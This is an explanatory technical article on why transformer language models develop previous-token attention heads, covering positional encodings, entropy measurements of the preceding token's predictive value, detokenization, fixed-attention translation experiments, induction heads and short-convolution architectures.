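# Why transformers learn to attend to the previous token, and what sinusoidal positional encodings contribute

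## What a previous-token head is

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a text, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every position in it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Components called attention heads move information between positions. A previous-token head is an attention head that puts most of its attention on the position just before the current one. Researchers have found such heads in translation systems, in the early language models BERT and GPT-2, and in more recent ones such as Google's Gemma 7B. These heads form during training without being designed in, although the training objective contains no term for attending to the previous position.

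### From tokens to attention weights

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a learned vector called its embedding. At every position, the model then computes a probability for each token that might come next. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly changes all the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

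Each position t carries a running vector, x_t, from input to prediction. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. On their account, an attention head moves information from one position's stream to another's, and where the head reads is entirely separable from what it copies.

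The choice of where to read works by matching. The head multiplies x_t by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies each x_s by another to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score a(t,s). Multiplying the two matrices together gives a single query-key matrix W, so that

a(t,s) = x_t^T W x_s

up to a constant scale. (The constant comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. They divide every score by the square root of the key's length, because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise give scores too large to train on.) A function called the softmax then turns scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

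In the four-token text "My dog barked loudly", a head might have the keys (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, 2) at the four positions, and the query (0, 3) at position 3, "barked". The dot products give scores of 0, 3, 0 and 6. The 6 is for "loudly", which the model has to predict from position 3, so reading it would make the task trivial. Language models therefore use a causal mask, which sets every score for a later position to minus infinity and makes its weight zero. The remaining scores, 0, 3 and 0, have exponentials of 1, 20.1 and 1. Dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.045 for "My", 0.909 for "dog" and 0.045 for "barked". Without the mask, "loudly" would have received 95 per cent of the weight.

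Give the same head the queries (1, 1), (3, 0) and (−3, 0) at positions 1, 2 and 4, and its complete attention pattern, rounded, is this:

| Reading from | My | dog | barked | loudly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | – |
| barked | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | – |
| loudly | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The large attention weights lie on the diagonal just below the main one, as they do in any plot of a previous-token head. The first row is an exception in every causal model, because the first token has no token before it and can attend only to itself.

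The weights determine only where the head reads, while another pair of learned matrices, the value-output path, determines what it copies. The head transforms each x_s into a value vector, averages these vectors using the weights, and adds the result to the stream at t. At "barked", the value vector of "dog" has 91 per cent of the weight in this average.

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one, which is two places before the token being predicted. At position 3, for example, the model predicts token 4. Token 3 is already in the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the model can use it without attention, through a direct path from embedding to output that captures which words tend to follow which. The previous-token head adds information from token 2.

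### Why attention needs to be told about positions

In the example, we assumed keys and queries that differ between positions in the right way. A real head computes them from the vectors x_t, so whether it can attend to the previous token depends on what those vectors contain.

If the input vectors contain only token embeddings, a(t,s) depends only on which tokens are at t and s, and the head's output is a weighted sum, which is the same whatever the order of its terms. Without a mask, rearranging the input only rearranges the outputs, so the vector computed for "bites" is the same in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (2018) describes the transformer without position information as "entirely invariant to sequence ordering". A causal mask weakens this a little, since position 2 can see fewer tokens than position 4, and a stack of layers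 can use that difference. But within the first layer, each position still receives everything before it as an unordered collection.

Without positional encoding, a head cannot single out the previous token when all the tokens are the same. In the text "ha ha ha ha", all four keys are equal, so all four scores at the last position are equal, and the head must give each position a weight of exactly one quarter, whatever W is. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) uses a counterexample with repeated tokens to prove that a single head without positional encoding cannot learn the previous-token pattern. In a toy experiment in *Sparse attention 4*, a very small model failed to learn a previous-token task without positional embeddings and learned it reasonably well with them.

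A positional encoding supplies what is missing. In the original design the model adds to each token embedding e_t a vector p_t that depends only on the position, and Vaswani and colleagues built this vector from sines and cosines of t. (Other designs learn the vectors, or act on queries and keys directly.) With x_t = e_t + p_t, and leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply to their vectors, the score in the first layer splits into four parts:

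a(t,s) = e_t^T W e_s + e_t^T W p_s + p_t^T W e_s + p_t^T W p_s

The first part compares a token with a token, the middle two compare a token with a position, and the last compares a position with a position. If W makes the last part large at s = t − 1 and small elsewhere, and keeps the other three from outweighing it, the head attends to the previous token regardless of the text.

*The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a trained two-layer, attention-only transformer, using random tokens so that ordinary word order cannot influence the result. When the model receives only its positional embeddings, one head in the first layer puts practically all its attention on the previous token. When it receives only token embeddings, nearly all of that head's attention goes to the special marker that opens the sequence. Given both, the head divides its attention mainly between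 those two places, with about 0.07 each on the current token and the token two back. The name "previous-token head" seems fair because the positional part clearly favors offset 1 (t − s = 1), though in use a good share of the head's attention goes elsewhere.

### How much attention is enough

The natural measure is the average weight on offset 1, which is α(t, t−1) averaged over every position from the second onwards and over many texts. For the small table above, it is 0.92. The cutoff for calling a head a previous-token head is a convention, and different authors have chosen different values.

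Two 2019 studies gave early systematic descriptions of these heads, both in models that do not predict the next word of a text. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. They concentrated on the encoder, which reads the source sentence and has 48 heads and no causal mask. They called a head "positional" if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90 per cent of the time. That position was always the token just before or just after the current one. Each positional head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in all three language pairs.

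They also mattered to the translation. Voita and colleagues added a penalty that switched heads off one after another, and found that removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads with positional or syntactic roles were the last to go. When few heads were left, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations too, apparently taking over the roles of removed heads.

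In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and can therefore attend to both earlier and later tokens. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each through its 144 heads. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put an average of more than half their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give each less than one per cent.

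The two tests can give different results. A head that always gives 0.3 to the previous token and 0.1 to each of seven others passes the first and fails the second. A head that gives 0.9 to the previous token at six positions out of ten, and nothing at the other four, fails the first and passes the second. Barbero and colleagues need a stricter definition for their proofs, under which a head can learn the pattern only if its weight on the previous token can exceed 1 − ε at every position up to some fixed length, for any ε greater than zero. This definition suits a theorem about what an architecture allows, but few heads in trained models would come close to meeting it on ordinary text.

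The number of previous-token heads in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the test used. The model, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. A very loose test averages each diagonal of a head's attention pattern over a batch of prompts and counts the head if offset 1 has the highest average. Nearly half the heads, 69 of 144, pass this test, but passing it is weak evidence on its own. A head that ignored the current token and spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would also pass, even though it has no preference for nearby tokens. Early in a text, there are only a few earlier tokens to share the attention, so each gets a large weight, and those large weights fall on small offsets. Over a 50-token prompt, such a head would average about 0.09 at offset 1 and about 0.07 at offset 2.

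Among the stronger candidates for previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, layer 3, head 3 (counting from zero) gives the previous token about two thirds of its attention, or twice as much as all other tokens combined. Layer 4, head 11 gives it about a hundred times as much as all other tokens combined. That head is far more precise than any other in the model, though it is less precise where the same token occurs twice in a row. Its precision depends partly on earlier layers.

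Being a previous-token head is therefore a matter of degree, and this model has one nearly pure case and many partial ones. Transformers have previous-token heads by any of these tests, but the number depends on the test, so a count means little unless the reader knows which test the author used.

### Heads that are easily mistaken for one

Several other patterns also keep to the neighbourhood of the current token, and an average can blur them together.

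A head may also attend to the current token, at offset 0. Barbero and colleagues found that in the first layer of Gemma 7B, head 5 does this and head 8 attends to the previous token. They acknowledge that the purpose of head 5 is unclear, since it gives a position information that the position already has. Elhage and colleagues show an intermediate case, a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the previous one.

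Other heads spread their attention over a window of recent tokens. *positional kernels of attention heads*, a study of GPT-2 small, distinguishes a local pattern (layer 0, head 7), a slow decay with distance (layer 0, head 9) and a nearly uniform spread (layer 0, head 5). A head whose window peaks at offset 1 passes the loose diagonal test, but it outputs a blend of several tokens, so later layers cannot easily determine which one came last.

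Some heads attend two tokens back. The two-layer model described above has one alongside its previous-token head. Based on positions alone, its attention weights are about 0.59 on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back. When token embeddings are included, the peak flattens into something like a weighted average over the last five tokens. This head matters for any explanation of previous-token heads because whatever mechanism lets a model pick out offset 1 evidently also lets it favour offset 2, though less sharply.

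The hardest heads to classify are those that attend to the previous token only when it has a certain content. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, as at the "m" in "I'm", and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Its average attention at offset 1 therefore depends on how many apostrophes the test passages contain. Grammatical heads can also look positional. Clark and colleagues found a BERT head that links particles to their verbs, as in "gave up", with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but always guessing the word to the left is right 91.4 per cent of the time. On particles alone, this head is hard to tell from a positional one. Testing on random tokens helps because they break up both grammar and habitual phrases, so a head that still attends to offset 1 on them must be using position.

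### What training does not specify

Clark and colleagues write that the behaviour of BERT's heads emerges from training on unlabelled text "without explicit supervision for syntax or coreference". Previous-token heads also emerge without explicit supervision. Ordinary training has no loss term that penalises a head for attending elsewhere than to t − 1, no labels marking the correct position, and no hand-written rule that fixes the pattern. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so the matrix W receives a training signal only to the extent that changing the attention weights would change those probabilities. The signal is even less direct in the translation models, where errors in predicting Russian or German words shape how encoder heads attend to English.

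The designers chose the softmax, the mask and the positional encoding, and any of these may make some attention patterns easier to learn than others, even without supervision.

The usual explanation of previous-token heads has two premises. The first is that the preceding token is useful for prediction in many texts, so a head that attends to it lowers the loss. The second is that positional encodings make neighbouring positions similar, so gradient descent finds the pattern easily. The explanation needs both premises because training may never find a useful pattern that is too hard to learn, and it would not reinforce an easy pattern that didn't improve prediction.

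Each premise also has to be stronger than it first sounds. The current token reaches the output without any attention, so the previous token has to be useful beyond what the current one provides. The position most similar to t is t itself, so similarity alone would seem to favour a head that attends to the current token. Similarity also doesn't distinguish left from right, because t − 1 and t + 1 are equally similar to t. Yet BERT, which has no mask to rule out the later position, has separate heads for each. Vaswani and colleagues gave a different reason for their encoding. They expected it to make relative positions easy to learn because, for any given offset, a fixed linear map turns the encoding of each position into the encoding of the position that many steps away. This could hold even if neighbouring encodings looked nothing alike.

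## How much the preceding token helps to predict the next one

The first premise is a claim about text, and one can test it without looking inside a transformer by measuring how much easier token t + 1 is to predict from tokens t − 1 and t than from token t alone.

### Counting in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p1, p2 and so on, the entropy is

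H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + …)

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely continuations give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a certain continuation gives 0. Entropy is also the lowest average loss any predictor can reach, apart from a change of unit. (Training losses usually use natural logarithms, which make one bit equal to about 0.69.)

A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a trigram is a run of three. Bigram counts show how likely each next token is after a given current token. Averaging the entropy of those distributions gives H(next | current), the best loss that a predictor can reach from token t alone. Trigram counts give H(next | previous, current) in the same way. The difference between the two is the conditional mutual information:

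I(t−1; t+1 | t) = H(next | current) − H(next | previous, current)

The gain from seeing token t − 1 as well as token t when predicting token t + 1 is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore the extra token. A head that copies token t − 1 can directly reduce the loss by at most this amount in a model that would otherwise have only token t.

Suppose that in some collection of texts, "to" is followed by "be" half the time and "the" half the time. Given "to" alone, the uncertainty about the next token is 1 bit. Suppose also that "to" is preceded by "want" half the time and "went" half the time, that "want to" leads to "be" in 90 per cent of cases, and that "went to" leads to "the" in 90 per cent. Knowing the token before "to" then reduces the entropy to −(0.9 log2 0.9 + 0.1 log2 0.1), or 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. If the more likely continuation followed in only 60 per cent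 of cases, the entropy would be 0.97 bits and the gain 0.03. The shift in probability is a quarter as large (10 points instead of 40), but the gain is only about an eighteenth as large, because entropy barely changes near an even split. A few preceding tokens that almost determine the next token can therefore improve prediction more than a great many that change its probability only slightly.

Token t − 1 helps predict token t + 1 only if it adds information that token t doesn't already provide. In a text that repeats "red green blue" forever, token t − 1 determines token t + 1, and the plain mutual information between them is 1.58 bits. But token t also determines token t + 1, so the mutual information conditional on token t is zero, and a previous-token head would not improve the predictions. Most published measurements of how dependence falls with distance use plain mutual information,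 so they are only indirect evidence of how much the preceding token helps.

### Measurements on letters and tokens

The oldest figures are for letters. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used frequency tables to put the entropy of English at 4.14 bits per letter with no context, 3.56 bits given one preceding letter and 3.3 bits given two. Those figures ignore spaces; counting the space as a 27th letter gave 4.03, 3.32 and 3.1. The second drop in each series, 0.26 or 0.22 bits, is the letter counterpart of I(t−1; t+1 | t) and is roughly a third to a half of the first drop. Shannon trusted the two-letter figures least because his trigram table left out letter groups that run across two words, and he filled the gap with a rough formula.

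For longer contexts he had no tables, so he asked a person to guess. The subject went through a hundred 15-letter passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, guessing each letter until the guess was right, and a separate test supplied 100 letters of context. The number of guesses gives an upper and a lower bound on the entropy. (Shannon calculated the first two rows below from letter frequencies instead.)

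| Letters known | First guess right | Bits left (lower to upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.5 to 3.4 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 to 3.0 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The samples were small, and the results vary irregularly (with 13 letters known, for example, the first guess was right 72 per cent of the time). Still, knowing the second letter back clearly helps, and so does knowing many of the letters before it.

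A token usually holds several letters, so the sizes of these gains do not carry over to language models. Direct counting doesn't work well for tokens, since a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 125 trillion trigrams. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead trains language models on growing amounts of text and treats their loss after n tokens of context as an upper bound on the true entropy. For short contexts, the bound levelled off as the training data grew, and models of different designs gave consistent results. The entropy fell with context length approximately as n^−0.325 on TinyStories, which contains simple machine-written stories, and as n^−0.265 on WikiText, which contains Wikipedia articles.

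If the power law holds from the first token onwards, these exponents give a rough estimate of how much each token of context reduces the entropy. Going from one token of context to two would multiply the entropy by 0.80 on TinyStories and by 0.83 on WikiText, so the previous token would remove about a fifth or a sixth, respectively, of the uncertainty that the current token leaves. The token before it would remove a further 10 or 8 per cent of that same uncertainty. These percentages slightly overstate the previous token's contribution relative to the earlier one's, because any information the two share is counted towards the previous token, which is added first.

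The previous token has less of an advantage when tokens are compared individually. Cagnetta and colleagues also measured the correlation between tokens n places apart and found that it falls roughly as n^−0.9. Token t − 1 is two places from the token being predicted and token t − 2 is three places away, so the correlation for t − 2 should be only about 30 per cent weaker. Neither figure accounts for the current token.

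Older studies of plain mutual information agree that dependence falls with distance but disagree about how it falls. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016), by Lin and Tegmark, reports that the information one symbol gives about another falls roughly as a power of the distance in English and French text. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) disputes this, partly because the evidence came from a Wikipedia file rather than standard prose. For part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on), *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) finds that a power law fits better than an exponential. The dispute is mostly about long distances, so it matters little when choosing between offsets 1 and 2.

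### Joining pieces of words

The previous token has a second use, because many words take up more than one token. If "error" arrives as "err" and "or", a model that reads only the second piece cannot tell whether the word is "error", "poor" or another with the same ending. Part of the benefit of joining the pieces is already in the conditional mutual information, since what follows "error" differs from what follows "poor". But that quantity counts only the very next token, while a vector that represents the whole word remains available to every later position. (Later layers have other uses for the previous token too, among them induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it.)

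*From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this assembly, called detokenization, as a core process in language models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides the most detailed causal evidence, mainly from Meta's Llama 2 7B. Busigin and Pinter split words that the model normally reads as one token, so that they could compare the results with the model's own vectors for the whole words. Late in the network, the vector at "or" in "po" + "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the vector for "poor" (identical directions would give 1). For "err" + "or" and "error", the similarity was only 0.48.

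The model's top prediction for the next token was more likely to match the whole word's when the resemblance was closer. The predictions matched 78 per cent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, and 24 per cent of the time in the lowest fifth. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word.

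To find where the first piece has its effect, Busigin and Pinter ran the model on pairs of words that share their second piece, such as "poor" and "error", and copied one component's output from the successful run into the failed one. They measured how far this moved the failed run towards the successful run's word. Copying the attention output of the second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap, more than any other single component. Three heads accounted for most of the effect. On a measure that suits both split words and ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same intervention closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for ordinary pairs.

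When the two words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do, copying attention closed 1 per cent of the gap. Copying the output of the layer's MLP, which transforms each position's vector separately, closed 53 per cent. Attention carries the earlier piece to the later piece's position, and the MLP combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found these two steps in all twelve models they tested, although only for words they had split themselves.

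It is less clear whether the heads involved are previous-token heads. Two-piece words can't settle this, because each input contained only an opening marker and the two pieces, so the only earlier piece was also the previous token. In words split into more pieces, some information about the first piece passes through the middle pieces, moving roughly one layer deeper with each position, as expected if heads read one step back. But when Busigin and Pinter corrupted all the middle positions at once, the similarity at the last piece fell by at most 9 per cent in three-piece words and 21 per cent in five-piece words. Much of the information must therefore reach the last piece by a more direct route, which a head that reads only the previous token cannot provide.

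*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) examines GPT-2's first-layer weights and finds that attention combines a preference for tokens that belong with the current one and a bias towards close tokens. The need to join word pieces can therefore lead a model to attend to nearby tokens, but it seems to favour heads that respond to content as well as position.

### Replacing learned heads with fixed ones

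If nearby tokens supply most of the information that attention uses, a model should do well with heads designed to attend to them. Two groups tested this on translation in 2020.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) removed the queries and keys from self-attention. Each head's attention weights instead followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token. The centre token received a weight of 0.40 and each neighbour 0.24, the same in every sentence. Both the encoder and the decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time, used this form of self-attention. The decoder's attention to the source sentence was still learned.

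Across eight translation tasks, replacing ordinary self-attention with fixed local patterns changed BLEU by anywhere from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 1.2. On English–Romanian, the ordinary model scored 33.0, the model with fixed patterns scored 32.9, and a model with no self-attention scored 27.0, so the fixed patterns provided nearly all of self-attention's six-point benefit on that task.

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed seven of the eight attention heads in every encoder layer, left the eighth to be learned, and did not change the decoder. Three of the fixed heads put all their weight on a single token, which was the current token for one head, the previous token for another and the next token for the third. Two covered the wider context on the left and on the right, beginning two tokens away,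 and the other two covered the whole sentence, with more weight towards its end or its start. With 2.9 million training sentences, the fixed model scored 24.63 on English–German and 30.61 on German–English, against 25.02 and 30.99 for the ordinary model. Fixing the eighth head as well made almost no difference.

They then masked one head at a time, in all encoder layers of the trained model, and recorded the change in BLEU:

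| Masked head | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese | Vietnamese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | +0.12 | −0.04 | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| Previous token | −3.05 | −3.26 | −2.71 | −3.04 |
| Next token | −2.08 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −2.15 |
| Wider left context | −1.42 | −2.85 | −2.82 | −3.09 |
| Learned head | −0.58 | −0.78 | −0.18 | +0.36 |

The head that attends to the current token contributes nothing measurable, which makes sense because that token is already in the residual stream. The previous-token head matters most for German, while the wider left context matters slightly more for Vietnamese. The performance drops from removing each head probably overstate how hard it is to replace, because the rest of the network was trained with that head and had no chance to adjust to its removal.

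These experiments support the claim that self-attention in a translation model can ignore content almost entirely and attend only near the current token, with little loss of quality. They do not show that previous-token heads alone suffice. When You and colleagues pointed all the heads in the lowest and highest layers to the left, the English–German score fell from 30.3 to 27.4. The fixed models were also somewhat worse at agreement between a subject and a distant verb. A translation decoder also has the whole source sentence to work from, so it depends less on its own recent output than a language model does on the preceding text.

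### What usefulness leaves open

Earlier tokens also help. If the power laws of Cagnetta and colleagues hold over the first ten tokens, the eight tokens before the previous one would together remove about 30 per cent of the uncertainty that the current token leaves, while the previous token alone removes a fifth or a sixth of it. At much larger scales, *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) finds that the mutual information between two adjacent stretches of text grows with their length over three orders of magnitude without levelling off.

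This weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because a head with a fixed offset can read only one place, and the gains from further back are spread over many places that differ from text to text. Short-range regularities vary less between texts. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, give the example that "Yesterday, the weather was" may lead to "nice" or "bad" but hardly to "cat", whatever the document is about. They assume this in their model of text and do not measure it, but the assumption seems safe. Offset 1 is then probably the best single choice, though not by a wide margin, so we should also expect some heads at other offsets, such as the head described earlier that looks two tokens back. Experiments on synthetic data in which another offset carries more of the information can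 test this more directly.

It is harder to see why usefulness should produce a specialised head. Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its weight to token t − 1 and 0.4 to token t − 2, a second head does the reverse, and both copy the same information v from each token:

h1 = 0.6 v(t−1) + 0.4 v(t−2)

h2 = 0.4 v(t−1) + 0.6 v(t−2)

Then 3h1 − 2h2 is exactly v(t−1). A later layer could therefore recover the previous token from two blurred heads as well as from one sharp head, except that this would triple any noise in h1 and double any noise in h2.

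The translation results support the same conclusion. You et al. also tried heads that copy a single token, which did slightly worse than the bell curves, scoring 29.8 against 30.3 on English–German and 31.4 against 32.4 on English–Romanian. Giving the heads different centres did help. With four layers each in the encoder and decoder, removing the feed-forward layers (another name for MLPs) lowered the fixed model's score by 3.2 points and the ordinary model's by 1.8, which is consistent with those layers doing some of the unmixing. Because nearby tokens are useful for prediction, we would expect heads to divide the nearby positions among themselves, and this roughly matches the many partial previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. Usefulness alone does not explain a head as sharp as layer 4, head 11.

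Training may not find a pattern even if it is useful, but the statistics of text make dependences on nearer tokens easier to detect. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, a model can exploit a dependence only when it has seen enough text for the correlation to stand out from sampling noise, and the amount required grows steeply with distance. By their exponents, detecting the link from token t − 2 to the next token takes about twice as much text as detecting the link from t − 1. Even with enough text to detect a correlation, a given model may fail to use it.

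The small-data experiments of Raganato and colleagues suggest that a model can fail to learn attention patterns that would help it. With 133,000 Vietnamese–English sentence pairs, the model with seven fixed heads scored 29.16 and the fully learned model scored 26.15, even though the learned model could have closely approximated the fixed patterns. Some of that gap may be ordinary overfitting, since the learned model has more weights to fit to few sentences. In the extreme case, a single head without positional encoding cannot learn to attend to the previous token, however many bits that token would contribute to the prediction.

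## What later layers gain from the previous token

Later heads can use a previous-token head's output to decide where to attend. This can be very useful even at positions where the previous token hardly changes the next prediction. The best-understood example is induction, which continues the sequence A B … A with B.

### The induction circuit

Take the text "a red fox saw another red", with each word as one token. If the phrase repeats, the next token is "fox". Two heads in different layers produce this guess together:

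1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "fox" attends to "red" and copies it. The stream at "fox" now carries the token "fox" and also a mark that means "preceded by red". Every other position gets a mark for its own predecessor.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "red" computes a query that matches the mark "preceded by red". Only "fox" carries that mark, so most of the attention goes there.
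3. The value-output path of the induction head copies the token "fox", which raises the probability of "fox" as the next token.

The mark has to look different from the token it stands for, or the second "red" would match the first "red" as well as "fox". Let U be the matrix that the previous-token head's value-output path applies. The stream at position s then holds e_s + U e_(s−1), and the part of the induction head's score that matters is

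a(t,s) = e_t^T W U e_(s−1)

which training makes large when the token at t equals the token at s − 1. The token at s itself doesn't appear in this formula, although it is the token that the head copies.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for this behaviour in 34 language models. They tested for it with sequences of random tokens repeated in the same order. They also measured how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, just as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the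 difference. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause it is mainly correlational.

One-layer models never formed induction heads. In the first layer, an attention score depends only on the vectors at the two positions involved. Compare "a red fox saw another red" with "a blue fox saw another red". The first layer receives the same vector at "fox" in both texts, and the same vector at the final "red", so any head in that layer must give the pair the same score. An induction head needs a high score in the first text, where "red" comes before "fox", and a low score in the second. Information about the token before "fox" must therefore already be at the position of "fox", and in an ordinary transformer only an earlier attention layer can move it there.

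This argument rules out the circuit in one layer, but not every one-layer solution to the task. In a copying experiment with 500 tokens, Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a two-layer model succeeded with vectors of length 16, while a one-layer model needed length 128 or more. A one-layer model can gather most of the context into one position and use the MLP to extract the answer, but this requires much wider vectors.

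Two-layer induction doesn't always require a previous-token head, either. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "red" to the first one and copies its position, which is 2. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 3. This works only if the stream contains positional vectors, as it does in GPT-2. So induction requires a one-step shift somewhere, and a previous-token head is one way to provide it.

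### Supplying the previous token for free

If the predecessor's identity is all that a one-layer model lacks, then a one-layer model that gets it by other means should learn induction. Olsson and colleagues tested this with an architecture they call "smeared key". Each head replaces the key at position j with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

k'_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is one trainable number per head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key. Training can push σ(α) towards 1, which makes the head an ordinary one, or towards 0, which gives every later position the key of its predecessor.

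To see what this does, suppose that a head scores 6 when a query and an unsmeared key come from the same word and 0 otherwise, and that σ(α) is 0.1. At the final "red" of the example, the scores and weights are:

| Token | Score, ordinary key | Weight | Score, smeared key | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| red | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| fox | 0 | 0.00 | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| saw | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
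| another | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| red | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The ordinary head finds the two copies of "red" and learns nothing about what followed. With smeared keys, the same head attends to "fox".

The smeared-key models had 12 heads per layer and trained on about 10 billion tokens, as did the ordinary models they were compared with. The one-layer smeared-key models developed the in-context improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and the two-layer versions developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models did.

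This is good evidence that attention heads benefit from information about the previous token. Training could have switched the mixture off, but the heads used it, and the one-layer models came to predict late tokens better than they otherwise could. The two-layer result suggests that induction takes longer to appear in ordinary models partly because they must first learn to retrieve the previous token. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where this mechanism may not be the full explanation.

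The experiment is less direct evidence about previous-token heads, because an in-context score doesn't show whether such heads still form when keys are smeared. It would be worth counting them in smeared-key models. Smearing changes keys but not values, so it helps determine where a head attends but doesn't copy the previous token anywhere. It would make a previous-token head redundant if the head only supported induction, but a head that helped predict the next token directly would be as useful as before.

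### Architectures with a built-in look-back

Several newer designs build in a similar shortcut, usually as a short convolution, which computes a weighted sum of the vector at one position and the vectors at the few positions before it, using the same learned weights at every position. Mamba and gated linear attention, two designs that replace attention with a fixed-size memory, use one, and Primer, a modified transformer, applies one to queries, keys and values. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), a later part of the same series, notes that two very large open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), have since adopted short convolutions. Both apply them to the keys, among other places, which closely resembles the smeared key.

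Allen-Zhu's own version, the Canon layer, looks back three tokens:

h'_t = h_t + w0 ⊙ h_t + w1 ⊙ h_(t−1) + w2 ⊙ h_(t−2) + w3 ⊙ h_(t−3)

⊙ denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication of two vectors, so each coordinate has its own four weights. A transformer layer can hold up to four Canon layers: one before attention, one on the queries, keys and values, one before the MLP, and one inside the MLP. Together they increase the parameter count of the larger models below by at most 0.15 per cent.

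In 16 training runs on one or two trillion tokens, Allen-Zhu compared ordinary transformers with transformers that had all four Canon layers. The last column shows what percentage fewer training tokens the Canon model needed to reach the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge and problem solving.

| Parameters, tokens | Mean of 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon | MMLU, without and with Canon | Tokens saved |
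|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 28% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7, 58.7 | 45.5, 46.8 | 37% |

Each model was trained at two learning rates, and in every row of the table the worse Canon run beat the better ordinary run on the average across 13 benchmarks. In earlier runs on 100 billion tokens, random variation between runs had mostly hidden the gain. The Canon models also applied rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position, to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the table shows the combined effect of both changes.

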